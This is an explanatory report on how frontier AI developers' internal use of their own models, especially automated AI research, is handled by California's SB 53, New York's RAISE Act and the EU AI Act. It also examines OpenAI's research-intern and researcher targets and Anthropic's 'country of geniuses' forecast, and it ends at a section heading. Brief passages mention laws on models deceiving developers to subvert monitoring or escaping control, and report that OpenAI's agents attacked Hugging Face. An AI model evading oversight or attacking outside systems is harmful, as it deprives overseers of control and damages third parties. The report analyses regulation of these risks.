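# How AI companies' public targets for automated AI research drew lawmakers' attention to internal use

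## What is internal use of an AI model, and how much of it did the law reach in 2025?

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. Many papers call this internal deployment. It matters most at the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their staff use these models to write code, analyse data and run experiments, including some that help build the next model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly how soon AI might take over much of that research. If they are right, the work will happen inside the companies, but legislators had written most AI law with products for customers in mind.

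### From training to release

After training GPT-4, OpenAI used it internally for six months before releasing it to the public in March 2023. Pistillo notes this timeline in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary that draws on the company's documentation.

Training and use are harder to separate with later models. Anthropic reported that it gave staff several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and that more of them adopted it over time. A model can thus go from experiment to everyday tool without a set launch date, which complicates the legal questions discussed below.

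Outsiders usually first see a model when it is released, when customers gain access and the company publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. A few are invited to see models earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such case, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models and learn how staff used them. According to Pistillo, METR estimated that the companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average.

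*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group Apollo Research, defines internal use as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The definition sets no time limit, so it covers models that the company releases a month later as well as those it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be performing tasks, which separates using a model from building it.

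The same model can pose different risks inside and outside the company. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may have permission to launch training runs on the company's servers. It may also have permission to read the company's private code and change experimental code.

This report centres on one internal use, automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development by choosing, designing, coding, running and analysing experiments. The automation can be partial or full. As of May 2026, Pistillo judged full automation not yet feasible, though models were completing longer and harder research tasks.

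Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a small example. According to the company, the agent made AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models it runs on. This doesn't show that each round of improvement goes faster than the last, which is the concern of people who fear runaway growth in capabilities.

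### Four kinds of statement

Companies make four kinds of statement about all this, and readers often run them together.

- A target is a result that a company says it is trying to reach by a date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", with a "true automated AI researcher" to follow by March 2028, in the words that Kwon and Casper quote.
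- A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, whether or not they are working to bring it about. Stix and colleagues quote one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's safety policy or a law requires extra safeguards. Pistillo cites Anthropic's threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It carries no date.
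- A measurement of present use describes how much the company already relies on AI. Amodei's report that AI generated roughly 90% of Anthropic's internal code, which Kwon and Casper repeat, belongs here.

The differences matter because a missed target means a company failed to do something, while a failed forecast means a person was mistaken about the world. A model can cross a threshold without anyone having predicted or wanted it.

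The 90% figure shows how easily forecasts and measurements get mixed up. In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year he gave about the same figure as a measurement, but only for Anthropic. The measurement doesn't show that the forecast came true for programmers in general, or how much of Anthropic's research AI was doing. A person may still choose the experiment and interpret the result when a model writes all the code.

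### California's SB 53

In April 2025, the law seemed to require very little of a company that used its own model in this way. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that "deploy" could often be read to include more than public release, but that the texts did not appear to govern internal deployment itself.

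California was the first American state to change this. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI announced its target dates about a month after the signing, so they did not lead California's legislators to write the clauses on internal use.

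The statute, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of the duties on internal use fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore doesn't require a report.

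Other clauses cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

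Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the state's reporting form must record whether internal use was involved. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, that can count as a critical safety incident even if no customer has ever used the model, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

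These are duties to plan, summarise and report. A California developer does not need anyone's permission to use a new model for its own research.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two versions, which treat internal use differently. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it.

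The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the text the governor approved, defined "deploy" as using a model or making it available to others, except for training or developing the model, evaluating models, or complying with the law. A large developer would therefore have needed a written safety protocol before using a model in its own operations. It could not have used the model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protocol also had to describe tests of whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

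Nothing in SB 53's clauses on internal use comes as close to addressing automated AI research as New York's RAISE Act did in its original form. How close that act came is arguable, because it exempted use for "developing the frontier model." The wording suggests that this exemption didn't extend to a model working on its successor, since the exception for evaluation expressly included "other frontier models" and the one for development didn't. No court will settle the question under the amended law.

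Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the original article with one that closely resembles California's law. The new text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines "deploy" as release to third parties. It uses nearly the same wording as California's law to require that the framework address extensive internal use and catastrophic risk from internal use. The same quarterly summaries go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

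New York's law is a little stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A company that wants a different schedule for its summaries needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state in writing. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York.

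### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

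Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act applies to internal use. The difficulty is that the Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. A system falls under the Act once a provider puts it "into service", which Article 3(11) expressly says includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, but a general-purpose model falls under the Act only once the provider places it "on the market". On a quick reading, a company could therefore use a model internally for years without having any obligations under the Act.

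Pistillo's best argument against the quick reading goes through Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles.

1. To be of much use inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and access to data, and a model with these additions is an AI system.
2. When the company makes that system available to its own staff in the Union, it puts the system into service.
3. Under Recital 97, a model that a provider builds into its own system and puts into service counts as placed on the market.
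4. So the rules for general-purpose models apply.

This argument is reasonable, but the same recital gives the other side some support. It excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. It also exempts a provider's own model when the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A company might claim this second exemption for its research agents, though a regulator might reply that an agent that builds the next commercial model is essential to a product.

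Another exception, in Article 2(6), covers systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. Kwon and Casper think commercial model development should not qualify. It also remains unclear what use "in the Union" will mean for a company whose researchers mostly work in California.

For models within the Act's scope, the Code covers internal use in more detail than either American law now does. It lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code must assess risks throughout the model's life and go ahead with developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. Their reports to the regulator must describe any use of the model in developing other models. But these detailed reports are due when the company places the model on the market, so their timing again depends on what that phrase means.

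### Three gaps

On the last day of 2025, neither American law was in force, and the Commission could not yet enforce the European rules. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and in a bill before the US Senate that could let a company's internal use escape oversight even once the laws are fully in effect. Their evidence is the wording of the laws, and their description of New York's law fits the amended text rather than the one Hochul first approved. They don't claim that any company has used these gaps to escape oversight.

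The first gap is that both state laws use "extensive" internal use as a test, but neither defines it. It is unclear whether two weeks of trials by one team would count, or whether the number of users or the company's dependence on the model matters. Research is also hard to distinguish from everyday operation when the model is routinely used for research.

The second is assessment at a single point in time. A released model changes in versions because customers want a stable product, but an internal model can change daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be substantially different, yet the company may not have to disclose anything new, because under both state laws it sets its own criteria for which changes are big enough to count. The quarterly summaries help somewhat, but they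 arrive after the changes have been made.

The third gap, and the hardest to close, is regulators' lack of information. They can learn about a model on sale from users' complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but an internal model generates none of these. Even a regulator that can demand documents must first know that there is something to ask about. New York's disclosure statements will help regulators identify developers, but not find out what those developers are running. California protects certain employees who report dangers, and New York's act has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities.

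Under both state laws, the regulator receives summaries and has no independent means of checking them. Early in 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. Neither state law specifies whether a summary would have to mention the survey.

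## What did OpenAI say it would build by September 2026 and March 2028, and has it done so?

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. No law required OpenAI to disclose these goals for automating its own research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

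That declaration is justified if "intern" is read modestly. But OpenAI wrote the definition and did the measuring itself. Its headline success rates are for tasks that take a working day or less, while its definition includes tasks that take a few days.

### The announcement

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Pachocki said OpenAI planned to have a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, which would significantly speed up human research. By March 2028, the company wanted a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own research projects. Pachocki expected to get there by further scaling up deep learning, and especially by giving models more computing power to reason while they work on a problem.

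Altman gave the same dates. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) reports that he said OpenAI was on track internally for both systems. The quoted phrase in the title is his description of the later one. The next day he posted a summary on X, which *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces. In it, he called the two systems "internal goals" and said the intern would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. He also warned that "we may totally fail at this goal". He wrote that OpenAI was publishing the dates anyway because the potential impacts were extraordinary and it thought openness was "in the public interest".

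These are targets rather than confident forecasts, since they came with a warning that OpenAI may totally fail to meet them. A reporter at The Information nonetheless singled out Pachocki's "very specific prediction". That reading is partly understandable, because saying that a company is on track is also a weak forecast that it will meet its target.

OpenAI also planned to use the intern internally, and Altman did not promise it to customers when he stated the goals. During the livestream he denied that OpenAI was hiding better models. He said it had prototypes and components but no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, a claim that outsiders had little means of checking.

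On the same day, OpenAI finished turning itself into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The change removed limits in its nonprofit charter and opened new ways to raise capital, according to a summary of Bellan's TechCrunch article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. Altman also said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, enough for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The dates were therefore probably meant partly for investors.

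### What the two names meant in 2025

Altman's post didn't say how to judge whether a system had met either target. "Intern" could describe very different levels of ability, since some research interns spend the summer cleaning data while others, halfway through a doctorate, produce a publishable paper. A system that could only match the data cleaners would be useful but unremarkable.

TechCrunch quoted OpenAI's description of the AI researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean an AI that handles entire projects and doesn't just answer questions. Such a system would differ in kind from a chatbot, but the description leaves open how large the projects are, how often the system has to succeed and who decides whether it has.

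In October 2025, a sceptic who wanted to check whether OpenAI kept its word could use little besides the dates and the number of GPUs. It was also clear that the researcher should be more autonomous than the intern and take on bigger work. OpenAI would have to explain later what else the names meant.

### The declaration of September 2026

OpenAI spelled out what it meant by "intern" on the day it declared the goal met. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defined the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. It said OpenAI had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), also noted that the result was based on the company's own metrics.

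Most of the evidence in the post is about how much OpenAI's staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work per day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, not on what the work cost OpenAI. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

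The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI added up the time that agents spent running across the research organisation, counted every eight hours as one workday, and compared the total with the hours its people worked. Before June 2026, the agents' total was smaller than the human total. Kahn's article opens by mistakenly calling the figure three days of research output. OpenAI wrote "effort", and an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full agent-workday without producing any research.

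Heavy use of coding agents doesn't by itself show that OpenAI has built an automated research intern. In *Research acceleration*, a short blog post on OpenAI's article, Simon Willison (2026) observed that working with coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did nearly everywhere else. Many firms relied on such agents without claiming to have an automated researcher.

OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main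 internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding office hours.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a good deal over the same period. More computing power would allow more experiments with or without agents.

The post's most direct evidence on the intern goal is how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's own figures would count against its claim if the definition did not include the words "under human direction".

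According to the same post, OpenAI had early evidence on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined the model to more secure research environments. The following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, researchers' GPU use for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Their GPU use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI inferred that researchers had moved some of their work to models without the new restrictions. A rule that covers only the most dangerous model may therefore slow a company's research much less than the drop in that model's use suggests.

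### The report of November 2026

OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. *The jagged frontier* estimated that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents had to complete the work on their own, so this measure is stricter than September's, under which a task could count as a success even if a person had helped.

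"Jagged" refers to the differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more that the Russian technology site ixbt.com took from the report, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
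| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving means running a finished model so that people can use it. The agents' low score on code for this is surprising at first, because researchers mostly used agents for code at the start of the year. The score is a good reason not to judge progress by how much code AI writes. Success rates varied similarly across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

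The median researcher's daily use rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), agents now ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. September's figure, 3.1 for mid-August, was per human workday, so the two aren't directly comparable. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per human workday, roughly two and a half times the mid-August level.

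There is much weaker evidence that all this activity made the models themselves improve faster. OpenAI tracks its frontier models on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. ixbt.com's article reports that the score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is slightly higher, but the two measures may not match exactly. Most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, so some of its effect may not have reached finished models yet. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck and computing power also limits progress.

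OpenAI also asked its staff where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named, and models with helping to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, the answers differed in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers there described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

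These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to tell who came up with an idea during a conversation. Still, they are more relevant to the March 2028 goal than any count of agent hours, because researchers have to come up with ideas, which interns mostly don't need to do.

### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI's September method was to study its researchers' real work. An ordinary benchmark, which gives every model the same questions, is less informative in one way but easier to interpret.

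1. OpenAI drew a random 2% of conversations from 1 January to 31 July 2026. This detail comes from a commenter, apparently quoting OpenAI's description of its methods, in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that is also titled *Research acceleration*.
2. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records into categories, to judge whether each task had succeeded.
3. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed.
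4. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and points on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the success rate a great deal. If the classifier marked 30 of 100 tasks as successes, 30 as failures and 40 as uncertain, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the uncertain tasks succeeded. OpenAI does not state in the text of its post how many tasks it left out.

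Ramez Naam, a critic of fast AI forecasts who has worked through both sets of data, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI updated the method for November. However, changing the classifier cannot fix one problem with using real work, which is that researchers choose what to hand over and their choices change.

Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and agents succeed at the November rates of 79% and 25%. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the tasks are monitoring, agents succeed at about 36% of tasks overall. If researchers then notice that agents are better at monitoring and raise its share to three-fifths, overall success rises to about 57%, although the model hasn't improved. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job are in the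 same group.

OpenAI acknowledged that the mix of tasks changed, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the rise from 23% to 46% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours*, 2026). But researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, in which case the figures understate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these explanations by running its March and October models on the same set of past tasks.

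The 46% is also a share of only the tasks that researchers delegated. A researcher who thinks an agent has no chance at a task will usually do it without one, so that task isn't counted. OpenAI's data therefore support a claim about nearly half of the research tasks that people thought worth giving to an agent, but not about nearly half of all research tasks.

But some failures aren't the agent's fault. Researchers sometimes give unclear or impossible instructions, and agents' tools sometimes break. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards for this before using them to criticise forecasts.

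### Did OpenAI meet the goal for the intern?

OpenAI kept to its date. The most obvious complaint is that people had to step in during most of the longer tasks, but on its own definition OpenAI can fairly answer that human interns need help too. Gear Live (2026), a small technology site, accepted the comparison but thought it limited what the milestone proves, calling a system that needs help with half its longer jobs "a very good tool". How damaging this is depends on what kind of help people gave, which OpenAI's figure doesn't show. It counts tasks with one or more interventions, so a task where someone quickly answered an agent's question counts the same as one where someone got it unstuck.

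The staff who work with these agents value them highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and they measure how useful the agents are, not whether they can do a research task from start to finish. The same researchers complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor judgement about research, and said that work that looked finished could need substantial correction.

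A more serious difficulty is that "can carry out" does not specify how often a system must succeed at a task.

- If once in a while is enough, a system that finishes one three-day task in ten qualifies.
- If it must succeed half the time, OpenAI's agents had nearly got there by October, unaided, on tasks of two to four hours.
- If it must succeed four times in five, the tasks have to be very short. Naam puts the length at about 16 minutes, even after his adjustment in OpenAI's favour.

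Most of the disagreement over the intern goal is about how reliable the system has to be. People who say OpenAI met the goal and people who call it marketing may be looking at the same data. The natural comparison is with human interns, but the headline figures in the two reports don't include how often human interns succeed at the same tasks.

OpenAI's headline figures don't cover tasks of a few days. Two or three days of work is 16 to 24 hours, and the longest group of tasks in those figures stops at eight. In October, the success rate was 46% for the group of shorter tasks and 35% for the group of longer ones, so it is reasonable to expect a lower rate for tasks of several days. The September claim also relied on success rates that ended in July. OpenAI may well have examples of agents completing multi-day tasks with some direction, which is all its definition requires, but its published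 rates don't establish how often this happens.

The September post also gives no figure for the chips that the agents ran on, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI met Altman's target of "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". Apart from the date, that was the only quantity he gave.

Outsiders can check some of the rest by giving GPT-6 Astra, which is on sale, research tasks of their own. They can't examine the conversations that OpenAI sampled, rerun its classifier or test models it hasn't released. They have only OpenAI's word for the usage figures, the success rates and the staff surveys.

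None of this suggests that OpenAI made up its numbers, and a company trying to exaggerate probably wouldn't have published a 25% success rate for inference code. By September 2026, OpenAI most likely had a system that could do many well-defined research tasks with some human help. Whether that system counts as an intern depends on a definition that OpenAI published only when it announced success.

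### What would count in March 2028?

The same thing could easily happen with the researcher, because OpenAI's descriptions of it have already shifted. In October 2025, OpenAI said the researcher would deliver larger projects autonomously. The company still named an automated AI researcher as a main goal in *Built for broad benefit*, which was online by June 2026, but it now expected that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems in tandem with its staff. The September post describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". By November, OpenAI was adding that its reports shouldn't be read to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

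These statements can be reconciled, since a junior scientist can run a project autonomously and still have a supervisor, and a company may aim for more than it expects to get. But they could lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI met its target. Suppose that in March 2028 agents do half of all research work at OpenAI, while people choose every question and supply nearly every important idea. The company would have achieved its "significant fraction" but not the "true automated AI researcher" in Altman's post.

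In a clear success, staff might give the system a broad question, such as how to make a certain kind of training more efficient. The system would choose the experiments, run them over weeks, drop what doesn't work and produce a result good enough to use in OpenAI's next main model. It would do this regularly, with people supervising but not having to fix its work. Kahn similarly describes the goal as a system that could set its own research questions and experiment with less human input.

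OpenAI is some way from the March 2028 goal it announced in 2025. The longest group in its headline figures has an upper limit of about eight hours, while a month of full-time work is about 160 hours. In August agents did very little high-level planning, and in November staff still credited people with most of the main ideas. If both are still true in March 2028, OpenAI will have missed the goal, however many agent-workdays it reports. The division of work may change quickly, and one researcher told OpenAI they had "no confidence" in keeping an edge in ideas for long.

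OpenAI could also miss the date on purpose. It wrote in September that it would slow or stop development of systems it couldn't adequately safeguard, and it had already paused some training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In an essay published the same day as the September post, Pachocki wrote that he expects progress to depend increasingly on how far developers can trust their monitoring of AI systems. In his view, the hard part of automating AI research is keeping people involved. A delay over such safety concerns would be little evidence of whether OpenAI was able to build the researcher.

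OpenAI can still make its March 2028 goal easier to check than its September 2026 one. Well before the deadline, it could publish the kinds of project the automated researcher must complete, the success rate it must reach and how much human help it may have, and then let someone outside the company judge the results.

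## What did Anthropic tell the White House about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter"?

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It suggested picturing them as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It didn't mention that these systems might do AI research or that Anthropic would be among the first to use them, so anyone who read the forecast as a warning about internal use was inferring that themselves.

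In June and September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its own engineering and research its AI model, Claude, was doing. As of December 2026, the company's forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" has neither come true nor failed.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei described how the world might look if AI goes well. Most of the essay is about areas such as medicine, poverty and government. Amodei first defined the technology, which he called "powerful AI" because he found the usual term, artificial general intelligence, imprecise and full of hype. His definition lists six properties.

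1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including a mouse, a keyboard and internet access, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them autonomously, asking for clarification when necessary.
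4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some of them specialised.

The word "country" refers to the number of copies of the model that could run at once. A company needs a very large cluster of chips to train a model, and it can then use the same chips to run many copies. Amodei thought that the clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough for millions of copies. He based his estimate of their speed on existing systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A million copies working at ten times human speed would read and write as much as ten million people.

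Amodei didn't think a country of geniuses would transform the world within days, because cells take time to grow, some data are scarce, and clinical trials have legal requirements. He expected such limits to hold it back at first, but thought it would find ways around some of them over time.

He wrote in a footnote that AI would probably build better AI, but that this would have a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what smarter systems could achieve.

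Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside to write about the five to ten years after its arrival.

### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was collecting comments for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic sent a ten-page submission that reused Amodei's definition but listed four properties instead of six.

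| | Amodei's essay, October 2024 | Anthropic's submission, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellect | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines |
| Interfaces | All those of a remote worker, with more skill than the most capable humans | All those of a person doing digital work, with no claim about skill |
| Long tasks | Hours, days or weeks | Hours, days or weeks |
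| Physical world | Controls existing equipment, and in theory could design its own | Controls laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Dropped |
| Teamwork | Copies work separately or together | Dropped |
| Date | As early as 2026, or possibly much later | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 |

Some of the edits only make the claim more modest, such as the change from being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner to matching one. Dropping the copies was a worse change, because Anthropic kept the word "country" but removed the reason for it. An official who had not read the essay could easily have pictured a single brilliant machine. One tireless Nobel-level colleague would greatly help a research team, but a million would do far more work than the rest of the company.

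Anthropic also gave the date in three ways that month, and they are not equally strong.

- In the submission's definition of powerful AI, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". This is a claim about what is possible.
- In the introduction to the same document, it wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. This is a flat prediction with a later deadline.
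- In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

The website's version makes the strongest claim of the three. It narrows "2027" to "early 2027" and replaces "could" with an expectation. It also credits the forecast to Amodei's essay, where he wrote only "as early as 2026" and allowed for a much longer wait. Whoever wrote the summary may just have been shortening a long document. People who hold Anthropic to "early 2027" are relying on wording that the company published but did not send to the White House.

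### What Anthropic asked the government to do

Anthropic's recommendations covered six areas.

- **National security testing.** The government should be able to test powerful AI models for dangerous capabilities.
- **Export controls.** The administration should restrict sales to China of the H20, an AI chip, and require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips.
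- **Laboratory security.** AI companies and intelligence agencies should share information about threats, and the government should set security standards for the computing clusters that train and run models.
- **Energy.** The country should build 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would by then take about five.
- **Government use of AI.** Agencies should find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work.
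- **Economic effects.** The Census Bureau should ask people and businesses about their use of AI, and the White House should examine how AI might change the tax base.

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Department of Commerce body that had agreements with AI companies to test their models. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop national security evaluations with intelligence and defence agencies. It also asked for secure computing facilities for running the tests and a team of specialists to analyse the results.

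Anthropic was mainly concerned about biological weapons and cyberattacks. It reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had put online for free, would answer most questions about turning biological agents into weapons. Anthropic did not ask for compulsory testing straight away. It argued that the government first needed the means to gather evidence of critical national security risks, and that developers should have to test their systems if there was such evidence.

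Such tests could have covered a model that a company used only internally, since Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic". But it did not propose that anyone test a model before the developer's own staff started using it. The specialists' job would include assessing "deployed systems", and the previous sections showed how much the meaning of "deployed" can matter. Anthropic's advice on laboratory security is mostly about thieves and spies.

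Two passages come closer to addressing internal use. Anthropic asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with a lot of independence. In its conclusion, it urged the government to encourage companies to share more about how they develop and test their models. A generous reader could take both passages to cover internal use, because a company that develops models with the help of AI would have to mention the AI. But Anthropic never explicitly mentions internal use or automated AI research in the submission, and it writes about customers when it describes what people do with Claude.

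### From the forecast to a worry about internal use

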